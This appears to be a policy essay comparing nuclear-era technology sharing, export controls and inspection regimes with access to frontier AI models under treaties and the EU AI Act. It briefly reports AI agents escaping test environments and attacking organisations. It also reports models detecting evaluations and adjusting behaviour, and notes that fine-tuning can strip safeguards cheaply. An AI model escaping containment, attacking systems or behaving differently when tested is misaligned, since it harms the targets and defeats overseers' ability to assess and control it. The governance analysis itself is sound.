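Article VIII.B imposes the only real duty to share knowledge. Suppose the IAEA equips a laboratory in a member country, and scientists there use the equipment to breed a hardier variety of rice. The country must give the agency the scientific results, and the agency must make them accessible to other members. The duty does not cover what the country's scientists discovered without the agency's help, or what the equipment's supplier knows about making it. The project agreement must separately settle rights in any invention. An AI body could copy this rule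 for research it had supported, but that would not give it a claim to a model a company had built with its own money.

Article IX.D requires a country to deliver material it has offered when the agency requests it. If a country has offered 100 kg of enriched uranium, the agency can tell it to send 20 kg to another member without delay. The supplier cannot choose which project receives the uranium, and it needs the Board's approval to change its offer. It is normally entitled to payment. The supplier decided how much to offer, so it could have avoided the duty by offering nothing. A similar rule for AI would address one of the gaps in Altman's proposal by stopping a company from cutting off a member in a dispute, but it would not apply to a company that had never volunteered to share its technology.

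Recipients have much less freedom once they accept help. The IAEA can examine the design of their equipment and approve the way they process used fuel. A country that leaves the agency remains bound by its project agreements.

### From a uranium pool to a broker

The original plan was more ambitious. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that governments with nuclear material, including the Soviet Union, give part of their stocks to an international agency. The agency would store and guard this pool, and scientists would find ways to use it in medicine, farming and electricity generation. Eisenhower also saw the pool as a modest form of arms control. Uranium in the agency's vaults could not go into bombs, and the United States could spare more of it than the Soviet Union could.

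The Soviet Union wanted a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and pointed out that power reactors produce plutonium, so spreading them could also spread the means to make bombs. The United States continued negotiating with a smaller group of countries, and the Soviet Union joined later. By the time governments adopted the Statute in October 1956, contributing to the pool had become optional, and a member could keep the material it offered in its own stores.

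The United States had meanwhile found a more convenient way to share nuclear technology. A 1954 law let it make agreements with individual countries, and it signed the first with Turkey in 1955 and dozens more afterward. The United States could choose its partners and set its own conditions, and buyers could deal directly with the country that had the uranium, so neither side had much reason to go through the IAEA.

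The pledges to the new agency were also uneven. The United States offered 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. The agency's first supply deal, in 1959, used none of this material. Japan needed three tonnes of natural uranium for a research reactor, and Canada provided it through the IAEA. The agency has since arranged fuel for other research reactors, usually in small amounts, but it never took on the role of storing and distributing the world's uranium.

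### Technical cooperation

Most of the IAEA's help today is advice, training and equipment. Governments propose projects, the agency's staff review them, and the Board approves the programme. For a cancer clinic, the IAEA might send a planning expert, buy a radiation source and pay for a doctor to train abroad. Other projects reduce pest populations by using radiation to sterilise male insects, which then mate without producing young.

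Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, puts the agency's annual spending on such assistance at $2.5 million in 1968 and $156 million in 2024. He estimates that this increase is about 50% more than inflation, world population growth and new members would explain. The sums are still small, averaging about $1 million for each of the around 150 countries and territories the agency helps, while a large power reactor costs billions. Goodman notes that most nuclear cooperation takes place through agreements between governments and contracts between companies. This is mainly how the number of countries with nuclear power has grown from six to 31 since 1968.

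Funding for the assistance programme is also largely voluntary, although Article XIV of the Statute requires all members to help pay for inspections. The IAEA sets a target for its Technical Cooperation Fund and suggests a share for each member, but it cannot collect the money as a debt. Its assistance rules, as reproduced on a third-party site, also let it accept gifts of services, equipment and facilities, but projects that nobody will fund have to wait.

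The IAEA is most careful with technology that could help a country make weapons. Its assistance rules list four "sensitive technological areas": uranium enrichment, the reprocessing of used fuel, heavy water production and the handling of plutonium. If the agency's staff and a government disagree about how the rules apply to a request, the Board decides. A country can expect practical help with getting a radiotherapy machine, but it will have to look elsewhere for an enrichment plant, which few suppliers will sell.

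### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA now owns a stock of uranium, though for a narrower purpose than Eisenhower had in mind. Its bank at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which is used in ordinary reactor fuel. This is enough to run a 1,000-megawatt reactor for about three years, according to NS Energy's *IAEA to establish low enriched uranium bank in Kazakhstan* (2015).

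The idea came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, which offered $50 million of the investor Warren Buffett's money in 2006. NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* explains that the aim was to reassure countries about their fuel supply so that they would not feel they had to build enrichment plants. One of NTI's conditions was that other contributors provide $100 million, and NTI announced that a $10 million pledge from Kuwait completed that sum. The Board approved the bank in December 2010, and the first uranium arrived on 17 October 2019, according to NucNet.

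The project raised $150 million in all, enough to cover the estimated cost of 20 years of operation. The other donors were the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Norway and Kazakhstan. The Astana Times' *IAEA purchases low-enriched uranium for LEU Bank in Kazakhstan* reports that the bank has no effect on the agency's regular budget.

The bank is a last resort for members whose supply has broken down in exceptional circumstances and who cannot get fuel on the market, from another state or by any other means, according to The Times of Central Asia. The buyer must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and no unresolved safeguards problem before the Board, and it pays the market price. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, which quotes the plant's operator, reports that nobody had yet asked for any of the uranium. An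 unused reserve can still reassure buyers, but it is hard to say whether the bank has persuaded any country to forgo enrichment.

Donors paid for the uranium and suppliers won an open tender to provide it, so the IAEA never had to compel anyone. An AI equivalent could buy computing time or model access in advance and reserve it for countries that lost their supplier. This would work only if a developer agreed to sell and its home government allowed the sale.

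### Two readings of Article IV

The best legal argument for a duty to share nuclear technology comes from Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its first paragraph recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. In the second, all parties "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of nuclear equipment, materials and information for peaceful use, and each has a right to take part in that exchange. Parties "in a position to do so" must also cooperate in developing peaceful uses, with regard for the needs of developing areas.

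Many developing countries see this as an obligation on exporters. The Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of about 120 mostly developing countries, took that position at the treaty's 2026 review conference in New York. In the movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), members that are party to the treaty called on exporters to fulfil their obligations under the second paragraph and on the conference to reject restrictions on the exchange of technology for peaceful use. In a second statement the same day, the movement said that limits on transfers to countries with comprehensive safeguards were inconsistent with the treaty's "letter and spirit".

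This reading has some support. The non-nuclear states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections partly in return for access to technology. "Undertake" is also a normal word for a binding promise, and if a supplier can refuse whatever it likes, it is not obvious what the promise adds.

On the narrower reading, parties must help the exchange along but may decide what they supply. An Arms Control Association article argues that "facilitate" is far weaker than "shall" and that "fullest possible" leaves open what is possible. The point about "facilitate" applies only to the first sentence of the paragraph, because the second uses "shall". But a rich country could satisfy the second sentence by paying for cancer clinics or training engineers, without sharing any reactor designs.

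The drafting history also supports the suppliers' position. According to Goodman, some governments proposed amendments to add an explicit right to fuel-cycle technology and a duty to supply fuel to the treaty, but the negotiators did not adopt them. The United States said at the time that Article IV would not override intellectual property rights or export controls and was not meant to compel suppliers. Goodman worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years, so he is hardly neutral, but the failed amendments are still good evidence because countries would not have needed to propose a supply duty if they thought the draft already contained one.

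The narrow reading therefore seems stronger for any particular technology. Article IV still matters under this reading, because a government would find it hard to defend refusing all nuclear trade and assistance to a country in good standing.

The treaty does not name a court to settle the matter, and its review conferences decide by consensus. The 2026 conference ended without agreement, the third in a row to do so (AP, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, 2026). *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran. Even without that dispute, the delegates would probably only have repeated the treaty's own words on Article IV, which Goodman considers the only language on these rights that everyone will accept. Members of an AI treaty that promised the "fullest possible exchange" of models would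 probably be having the same argument 50 years later.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In practice, the suppliers' interpretation prevails because they issue the export licences. They coordinate their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 48 participating governments in May 2026 (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Seven governments, including the Soviet Union, held the group's first meetings in London in 1975, a year after India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

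The group's guidelines are not legally binding, and it does not vote on individual exports. Each government applies the guidelines through its own law and decides which exports to license, as the group explains in a paper reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). For most nuclear items, the main condition is that a non-nuclear-weapon state buying them must have comprehensive safeguards. Even if the buyer meets every formal requirement, suppliers must also be satisfied that the sale would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons.

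Enrichment and reprocessing technology gets stricter treatment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) guidelines asked suppliers only to "exercise restraint" over such exports. The group later added a list of criteria, in an amendment that EDAM (2012), a Turkish think tank, reproduces. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), the buyer should meet at least these conditions:

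- It belongs to the NPT and complies with it, and has no serious safeguards breach under consideration by the IAEA Board.
- It has effective export controls of its own, so that the technology does not simply move on to a third country.
- It has promised the supplier not to use the technology for explosives, to keep safeguards in place permanently, and to meet agreed standards of security and safety.
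- It has an Additional Protocol in force or, until then, takes part in a regional inspection system that the Board has approved. This alternative accommodates Argentina and Brazil, which run such a system together.

A buyer that meets all the conditions may still not learn how the technology works. Under the guidelines, suppliers should provide equipment for established enrichment methods "under conditions that do not permit or enable replication of the facilities". The industry calls this a black box. Urenco's plant in New Mexico uses centrifuges made by a European company, and the United States gets the enriched uranium but not the know-how to build the centrifuges. Suppliers should also seek a binding promise that the plant will not enrich uranium above 20%.

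A black-box centrifuge falls between user access and technology transfer, because the machine is in the buyer's country but its design remains secret. Model weights would be much harder to supply on these terms, because the recipient could copy the file, whereas someone with a centrifuge would have to take it apart and work out how to make another.

The group says that few NPT members have been refused items on its control lists, and that almost all refusals concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. This is the suppliers' own account, and it leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal. The developing countries' complaint of double standards has some merit. In 2008 the group exempted India from the comprehensive safeguards condition, although India had never joined the NPT and had tested nuclear weapons. NPT members still face restrictions on enrichment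 technology.

### The 1946 plan for international ownership

The United States had once proposed a far more powerful agency. In March 1946 it published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, named after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Lilienthal led the consultants who wrote the report. The most influential of them was Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos.

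The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail. A country with its own enrichment plant could switch from making reactor fuel to making material for bombs, and inspectors would notice in time only if they understood the plant as well as its operators did. Able scientists were also unlikely to choose a career policing other people's work. The consultants proposed giving all the dangerous activities to an international Atomic Development Authority. If the Authority alone were allowed to run enrichment plants, any other enrichment plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what its owner intended.

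The Authority would have controlled the world's uranium and thorium and run the plants that made material for weapons. It would also have done the research needed to stay ahead of any country that cheated. Countries and private firms could have done safer work under licence, such as research with radioactive isotopes. The Authority would have spread its plants around the world so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory.

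This would have been a very large transfer of technology to an international body. The United States would have disclosed its knowledge in stages and eventually given up its plants. Private owners would have been affected mainly in mining. Union Minière, a Belgian company, owned the mine in the Congo that had supplied much of the uranium for the first American bombs.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had appointed to present the American proposal, took a revised version to the UN on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority's power to own or manage dangerous activities but added that violators must be punished and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working.

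For Moscow, this meant opening its territory and giving up its own bomb project while the Americans still had an arsenal. Moscow also expected the United States and its friends to hold a majority in the Authority. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, and the Security Council veto would remain. Under his plan, the Americans would have given up their lead before they had a reliable way to check whether anyone else was building a bomb.

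The UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the main points of the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet participation, and the talks produced no agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Acheson thought that Baruch's demand on the veto had needlessly made agreement harder, since a major power that broke the treaty would probably cause a war whatever the voting rules were. A softer proposal might have kept the talks going longer, but it probably would still have failed, because Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and showed no willingness to stop it. An international AI authority would face a similar problem over the order of steps if the leading country had to hand over its models before it could check what its rivals were building, or if the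 rivals had to accept inspection while the leading country kept its lead.

### Who owned the technology

Baruch did not have to ask American companies for their reactors because the US government controlled them. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 gave the new US Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country and of nearly all the plants that could produce it in quantity. It also barred patents on inventions useful only for making such material or for nuclear weapons. General Electric and Union Carbide ran major plants as government contractors. The state also controlled nuclear work in Britain, France and the Soviet Union.

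The same act restricted the sharing of nuclear secrets so tightly that even Britain, America's wartime partner, lost access. Congress was closing off the technology the same summer that Baruch offered to place it under international control. The obstacle was political, because the government owned the technology and could have shared it if Congress had agreed.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 first let private companies build and own reactors under licence. They still had to lease enriched fuel from the government until Congress allowed private ownership of it in 1964, and the government kept the enrichment plants for decades after that. The 5,000 kg of uranium-235 that Eisenhower offered to the IAEA in 1956 was government property.

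By the time governments negotiated the NPT in the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse were selling reactors abroad and had designs and know-how to protect. This helps explain the American statement about intellectual property in the Article IV talks. The treaty's drafters could no longer treat nuclear technology as something governments simply owned and could give away.

Private companies have owned frontier models from the start. An American president could not pledge OpenAI's or Anthropic's weights to an international pool as Eisenhower pledged uranium, because the government does not own them. It would first have to buy them, persuade the companies to provide them, or find a legal power to take them. The governments that created the IAEA did not face this obstacle, and they still refused to accept a general duty to supply.

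## What sharing access to an AI model would involve

A government that wanted access to a private AI model could ask for a few weeks of testing, a steady supply of the model's answers, or a copy of the model itself. The developer can stop the testing or the supply of answers, but it cannot end the government's use of a copy or erase what the government has already learned.

### Grades of evaluator access

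The simplest test is to send the model questions and read its answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access opens up almost everything. Both can include fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. The table summarises the paper's classification.

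| Grade | What the tester can do | What this helps establish | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Question the model, sometimes see its written reasoning, and sometimes use a version without refusals or filters | Dangerous abilities that ordinary questioning brings out, and how well the filters work | Dangerous answers and ways around the filters |
| Grey-box | Also see how likely the model was to choose each possible next word, view some internal values, and fine-tune the model | How often the model really succeeds, and abilities that its safety training had hidden | Design details such as the model's size, and methods for removing safeguards |
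| White-box | Also view and change all the internal values, and control how fine-tuning alters the weights | Abilities and hidden behaviour that questioning misses | Possibly enough to reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights |

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 times to write working attack code, and it fails every time. The model may be unable to do it, its safety training may be getting in the way, or the tester may have asked badly. If a version without refusals also fails, that rules out safety training as the cause. If the model succeeds after fine-tuning on a handful of examples, it probably already had most of the ability.

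Black-box testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is absent. Charnock et al. cite Che et al. (2025) and Hofstätter et al. (2025) as evidence that tampering with a model's internals can uncover dangerous behaviour that questioning misses.

Even white-box access may not show a regulator how a model behaves outside tests. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, cites research showing that recent models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, and argues that full access to weights and training logs does not solve this problem. Nuclear inspectors do not face it, because measuring uranium does not change its enrichment level.

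A developer can give testers deep access without giving them a copy of the model. It can offer the necessary tools through an API, which keeps the weights on its own servers, or invite testers to its offices. It can also set up a reading room for sensitive papers, much as nuclear plants use managed access. Secure enclaves, protected areas inside a computer chip, could let testers run an analysis without seeing the weights. Charnock and colleagues think such tools still need to become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale.

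The developer can close a tester's account when the work ends, but it is harder to keep what the tester learned from spreading, especially if the testing firm later evaluates a competitor's model. Once the account is closed, nobody can repeat the test unless the developer keeps that version of the model available.

### Documents, time and money

Testers can also ask for documents on the training data, how the developer runs the model, the developer's own test results and its safety measures. For training data, access can range from a list of excluded topics to permission to search the data itself. A developer can sometimes give a useful answer without showing the document. For example, OpenAI confirmed to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, though METR had to trust that this was true.

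Time is often the tightest limit on evaluators. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for at least 20 working days for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run existing tests, but not to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

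Testing one model also reveals little about the company's other models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of audit that gradually extend from a single system to the whole company:

- Level 1 lasts from a few weeks to a few months and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. The auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value.
- Level 2 lasts for months and costs $1 million or more. Auditors get grey-box access, interview staff and repeat some of the company's own tests. They can find carelessness, but not a secret model.
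- Level 3 is continuous oversight over several years, with white-box access and the right to examine any part of the company. It should catch most concealment, including large undeclared training runs.
- Level 4 is meant to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors. It includes short-notice visits and checks on the chips themselves.

The last two levels could each cost several million dollars a year. The authors call their cost estimates highly uncertain, and several of them work for organisations that might sell such audits. They say neither level is feasible yet, but in January 2026 they thought that, with heavy investment, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. They describe level 4 as "treaty-grade", so rival governments that wanted to check on each other's companies would need a kind of inspection that nobody can yet carry out.

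A treaty would also have to define its terms. Brundage and colleagues call their lowest level of access black-box, even though it includes the model's raw scores for each possible next word, while Charnock and colleagues classify access to those scores as grey-box. It would be safer for the treaty to list what testers may do than to rely on these labels.

### The EU's power to demand access

The EU's AI Act appears to be the strongest compulsory rule now in force. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and include all the frontier models discussed here. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and other information that show whether a developer is complying. Each request must include a deadline and a warning of possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

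If the answers are not enough, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks (large-scale harm from the most capable models), particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* page says the Commission can request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

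Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* of July 2026, access to an AI model can include its weights, its source code and the computers that host it. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

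The Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions and train its next model to pass them. Switching off the logging also removes a record that might show whether an evaluator had misused the model. Outside experts must keep business secrets confidential. The developer can object to an expert it considers unsuitable, but the Commission decides whom to appoint.

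The regulation does not specify whether "access to model weights" means examining them on the developer's servers or receiving a copy, and the technical conditions must be settled in each request. The question may soon matter, because the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. If the weights had to move there, thieves would have a second place to steal them from, which is one of the main risks of technology transfer.

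A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings, if it has initial evidence of a breach.

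The EU began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security and outside testing, and sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

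The Commission then turned to incidents from earlier in the year. During tests, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's agents had attacked three organisations. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Commission had sent both companies further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

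Virkkunen also said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This is a basic weakness of Article 91, because a company can report only what it has noticed.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the AI Office's inquiry in October, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about what the law covers. The Act has exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during testing. But the Commission could argue that the companies had failed to assess the risks of that research properly.

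In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. This suggests it had not yet used its power under Article 92 to demand access to either company's models.

### Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States

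Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models by agreement with developers. In August 2024 the American center, then under a different name, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release. Neither body can fine a developer that refuses, and developers can negotiate what the testers see and for how long.

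Voluntary testing has sometimes gone further than the law required. In May 2026, three months before the EU's powers took effect, the British institute was the only public authority in Europe to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being asked.

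Developers may cooperate more readily with an institute that cannot punish them for what it finds, and they get useful results from skilled testers. But this arrangement is least reliable when a developer has something to hide or is rushing to release a model. The US government has also blocked testing by the British institute, so testing may not happen even when a developer is willing.

### User access: a hypothetical order to reserve capacity

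With user access, the developer keeps the model and supplies answers from it. Each answer takes computing time, so a developer required to serve other countries would have to give up some of its capacity.

In a hypothetical example with round numbers, a regulator orders a developer to reserve 5% of its computing capacity for 40 countries that have no frontier developer of their own. At full load, the developer's computers process 10 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes.

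The reserved share is 500 billion tokens a day, or 12.5 billion per country if divided equally. If a short exchange takes 2,000 tokens, each country gets 6.25 million exchanges a day. That is more than one a day per person in a country of 5 million, but only about one a month per person in a country of 200 million. If government programmers used the model for long tasks of a million tokens each, a country's entire allowance would cover 12,500 tasks a day.

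Suppose the developer normally charges $5 per million tokens and the regulator sets a price of $2. The developer would lose $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year, if it could otherwise have sold all the reserved capacity. The regulator would have to decide whether the developer, its other customers or the member governments should bear that cost.

The percentage is only one part of the order. The regulator would also have to settle the terms below.

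| Term | What the order must settle | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Whether users pay the market price, the cost of the service or nothing | The developer sets a price that few can afford |
| Priority | Whether the share is guaranteed at busy times, and who can use idle capacity | Foreign users are served only at night, or expensive computers stand idle |
| Model | Whether users get the newest model | The developer supplies an old one |
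| Safeguards | Which requests the developer may refuse, and who can suspend a user or country | The developer has to serve an attacker, or cites safety to cut off a country it dislikes |
| Permitted uses | Whether users may resell access, or use it for military work, surveillance or training another model | A government uses subsidised access to spy on its citizens |
| Liability | Who pays if a user causes harm | The developer pays for damage by a customer it would have turned away |

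The choice of model affects how many tokens a country receives as well as their quality. If a new model needs four times as much computing per token, the same 5% produces only 125 billion tokens a day. A country might prefer a fixed number of tokens, but then the developer would have to set aside more capacity every time it released a larger model.

Safeguards are probably the hardest term to get right. A developer prevents misuse largely by refusing requests and closing accounts, but the order is meant to limit its freedom to refuse. One compromise would let the developer suspend an individual user immediately but allow only the regulator to suspend a whole country. The regulator would then need to see evidence of the misuse, which could include private conversations.

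User access can also give away some of the model's value, because a customer can collect many of its answers and use them to train a competing model, a practice known as distillation. If the service includes fine-tuning, customers may also be able to weaken the model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on only ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20.

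The developer can end a user's access almost immediately, although it cannot take back answers already supplied. This reassures the developer but is a serious weakness for a country that has built hospital or tax systems around the model. Gomes adds that cheap access does not remove this dependence, because the country's data must still pass through a foreign company.

### Handing over the weights

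In a technology transfer, the developer hands over a file. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each would take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. With suitable computers, the recipient could run the model without an internet connection, train it further and make unlimited copies. The recipient could also remove the model's safeguards. According to Gomes, Britain's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that this could take only a few dozen training examples and a few minutes.

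Nobody can reliably recall the file, because a country could return the drive and keep a copy elsewhere, and no inspection could realistically prove that it had not. When a country returns uranium, by contrast, it no longer has that material, and an inspector can weigh what is left. A treaty could require deletion and penalise a breach, but somebody would first have to discover the hidden copy. The Commission's power to order the recall of a model, which etailment mentions, can stop a company from offering the model in Europe but cannot retrieve copies that others have already made.

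The weights are also less useful on their own. They do not include the training data or the know-how to build the next model, and a frontier model needs many advanced chips to run. Gomes cites a 2024 study in which Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins found public cloud computing centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips used for AI. A country without such chips would have to rent them abroad and still depend on a foreign supplier. For many countries, a smaller model that runs on ordinary servers would be more useful.

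Developers may eventually have an intermediate option, similar to the sealed centrifuges that suppliers sell to other countries. The developer would encrypt the weights so that they ran only on protected chips in the recipient's country. Gomes supports this general approach, with chips that can verify what they are running and where they are, but acknowledges that many older chips lack these features and that checking chips on a large scale would be difficult. Anyone who broke the encryption would have a working model to copy.

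### Does wide access improve security?

Supporters of open weights argue that wide access makes AI safer, because more researchers can find flaws and fewer people depend on a few companies. Gomes also argues that restrictions push users towards unsupervised tools. He points to a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

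Neither example provides much evidence about frontier weights. The smuggling case shows that some buyers evaded the export controls, but not how many chips the controls kept out. The survey is about employees breaking their employers' rules. A better example is DeepSeek R1, which a Chinese company released with open weights in January 2025 despite American restrictions on chips. The company claimed that the model rivalled the leading closed models. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one achieves little.

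The argument that wide access spreads danger is strongest when no equivalent model is available. A criminal with a copy of the model can remove its safeguards and work unobserved, and the developer cannot cut off their access. Gomes correctly objects that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning services, but a developer can shut down such a service once it discovers the problem.

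Most defenders do not need the weights. A company looking for flaws in its own software can use a model through an API, and a safety researcher can often work with grey-box or white-box access on the developer's servers. Some users do need them, such as a hospital that is not allowed to send patient data abroad, but a smaller or older model may be good enough for them.

The case for caution seems stronger for the newest models. A developer that keeps its weights private now can still release them later, but it cannot reverse a release. Waiting becomes less useful as other models catch up, so a duty to share older weights would be much easier to defend than a duty to share the latest ones.

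### Counting uranium and examining a model

Nuclear inspectors rely mainly on measuring uranium, which tells them little about how to build a centrifuge. An AI inspector checking whether a model can help design a weapon has to examine the model's abilities, and the most thorough tests involve the weights, so they could expose the company's most valuable asset.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She notes the common objection that AI is digital and hard to detect. In one of the works she reviews, Ding studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with Russia and China and found that sharing more complex safety technology takes a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. This problem would probably be worse for AI, because the file that needs testing is often the same one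 that needs protecting.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) responds to the objection that AI is hard to detect by arguing that frontier models need physical resources, namely huge data centres and a regular supply of advanced chips. He estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much power as a city of a million people. Many steps in making the chips depend on only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

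Inspectors could count chips much as they count uranium. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the model, so the developer's secrets are safe.

This method could help detect a large secret training run, but it would not show whether a declared model was dangerous. Belfield accepts that testing for danger would require controlled access to the model and perhaps to its weights. Chip counts would also be a poor way to find a stolen model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. His approach also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power. He acknowledges that the approach would be much less attractive if developers found more efficient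 methods or could spread training across many smaller sites.

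## How a treaty duty reaches a private company

A treaty binds the governments that join it, not the companies in their territory. If governments agreed tomorrow that an international body could test frontier models, OpenAI could still turn the testers away until American law obliged it to let them in. (EU law is the main exception, because the EU can impose duties on companies directly.)

A treaty duty normally reaches a private company in four steps. Governments agree on the treaty, and each one passes a law to carry it out. A national authority, usually an office in a ministry, then applies the law to particular companies. If a company refuses to comply, a national court decides what happens next.

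The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best example, because its inspectors regularly enter privately owned factories. The Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the Convention as one of the models for its "Compute Pause Button", a plan to stop AI training runs above a set amount of computing power.

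### From treaty to national law

In the text published by the OPCW, the Convention's duties fall on "each State Party". A government must destroy the chemical weapons in any place under its jurisdiction or control, whether that is an army depot or a private warehouse. The Convention does not directly bind the warehouse's owner, so Article VII requires every member to pass the necessary legislation, criminal law in particular, according to *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from VERTIC, a London non-profit that helps governments draft such laws.

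Many members have not fully written the treaty into national law. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 states had reported passing a law by 31 July 2025, but only 130 had covered all the basic measures, such as penalties and controls on listed chemicals. The remaining 27 members had no law or had sent no information, and only nine of them answered that year's questionnaire. These figures rely on governments' own reports. A government without such a law may be obliged to allow an OPCW inspection but have no legal power to make a factory owner accept it.

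The United States took about three years to complete the process. The Senate approved the Convention in April 1997 and took up an implementing bill soon afterwards (Congressional Record, *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997*, 1997), but Congress did not pass the final law until October 1998. The Commerce and State Departments proposed detailed rules in July 1999 (Federal Register, *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, 1999), and inspectors first visited American chemical companies in 2000. Over a similar period, an AI developer would probably replace its best model several times.

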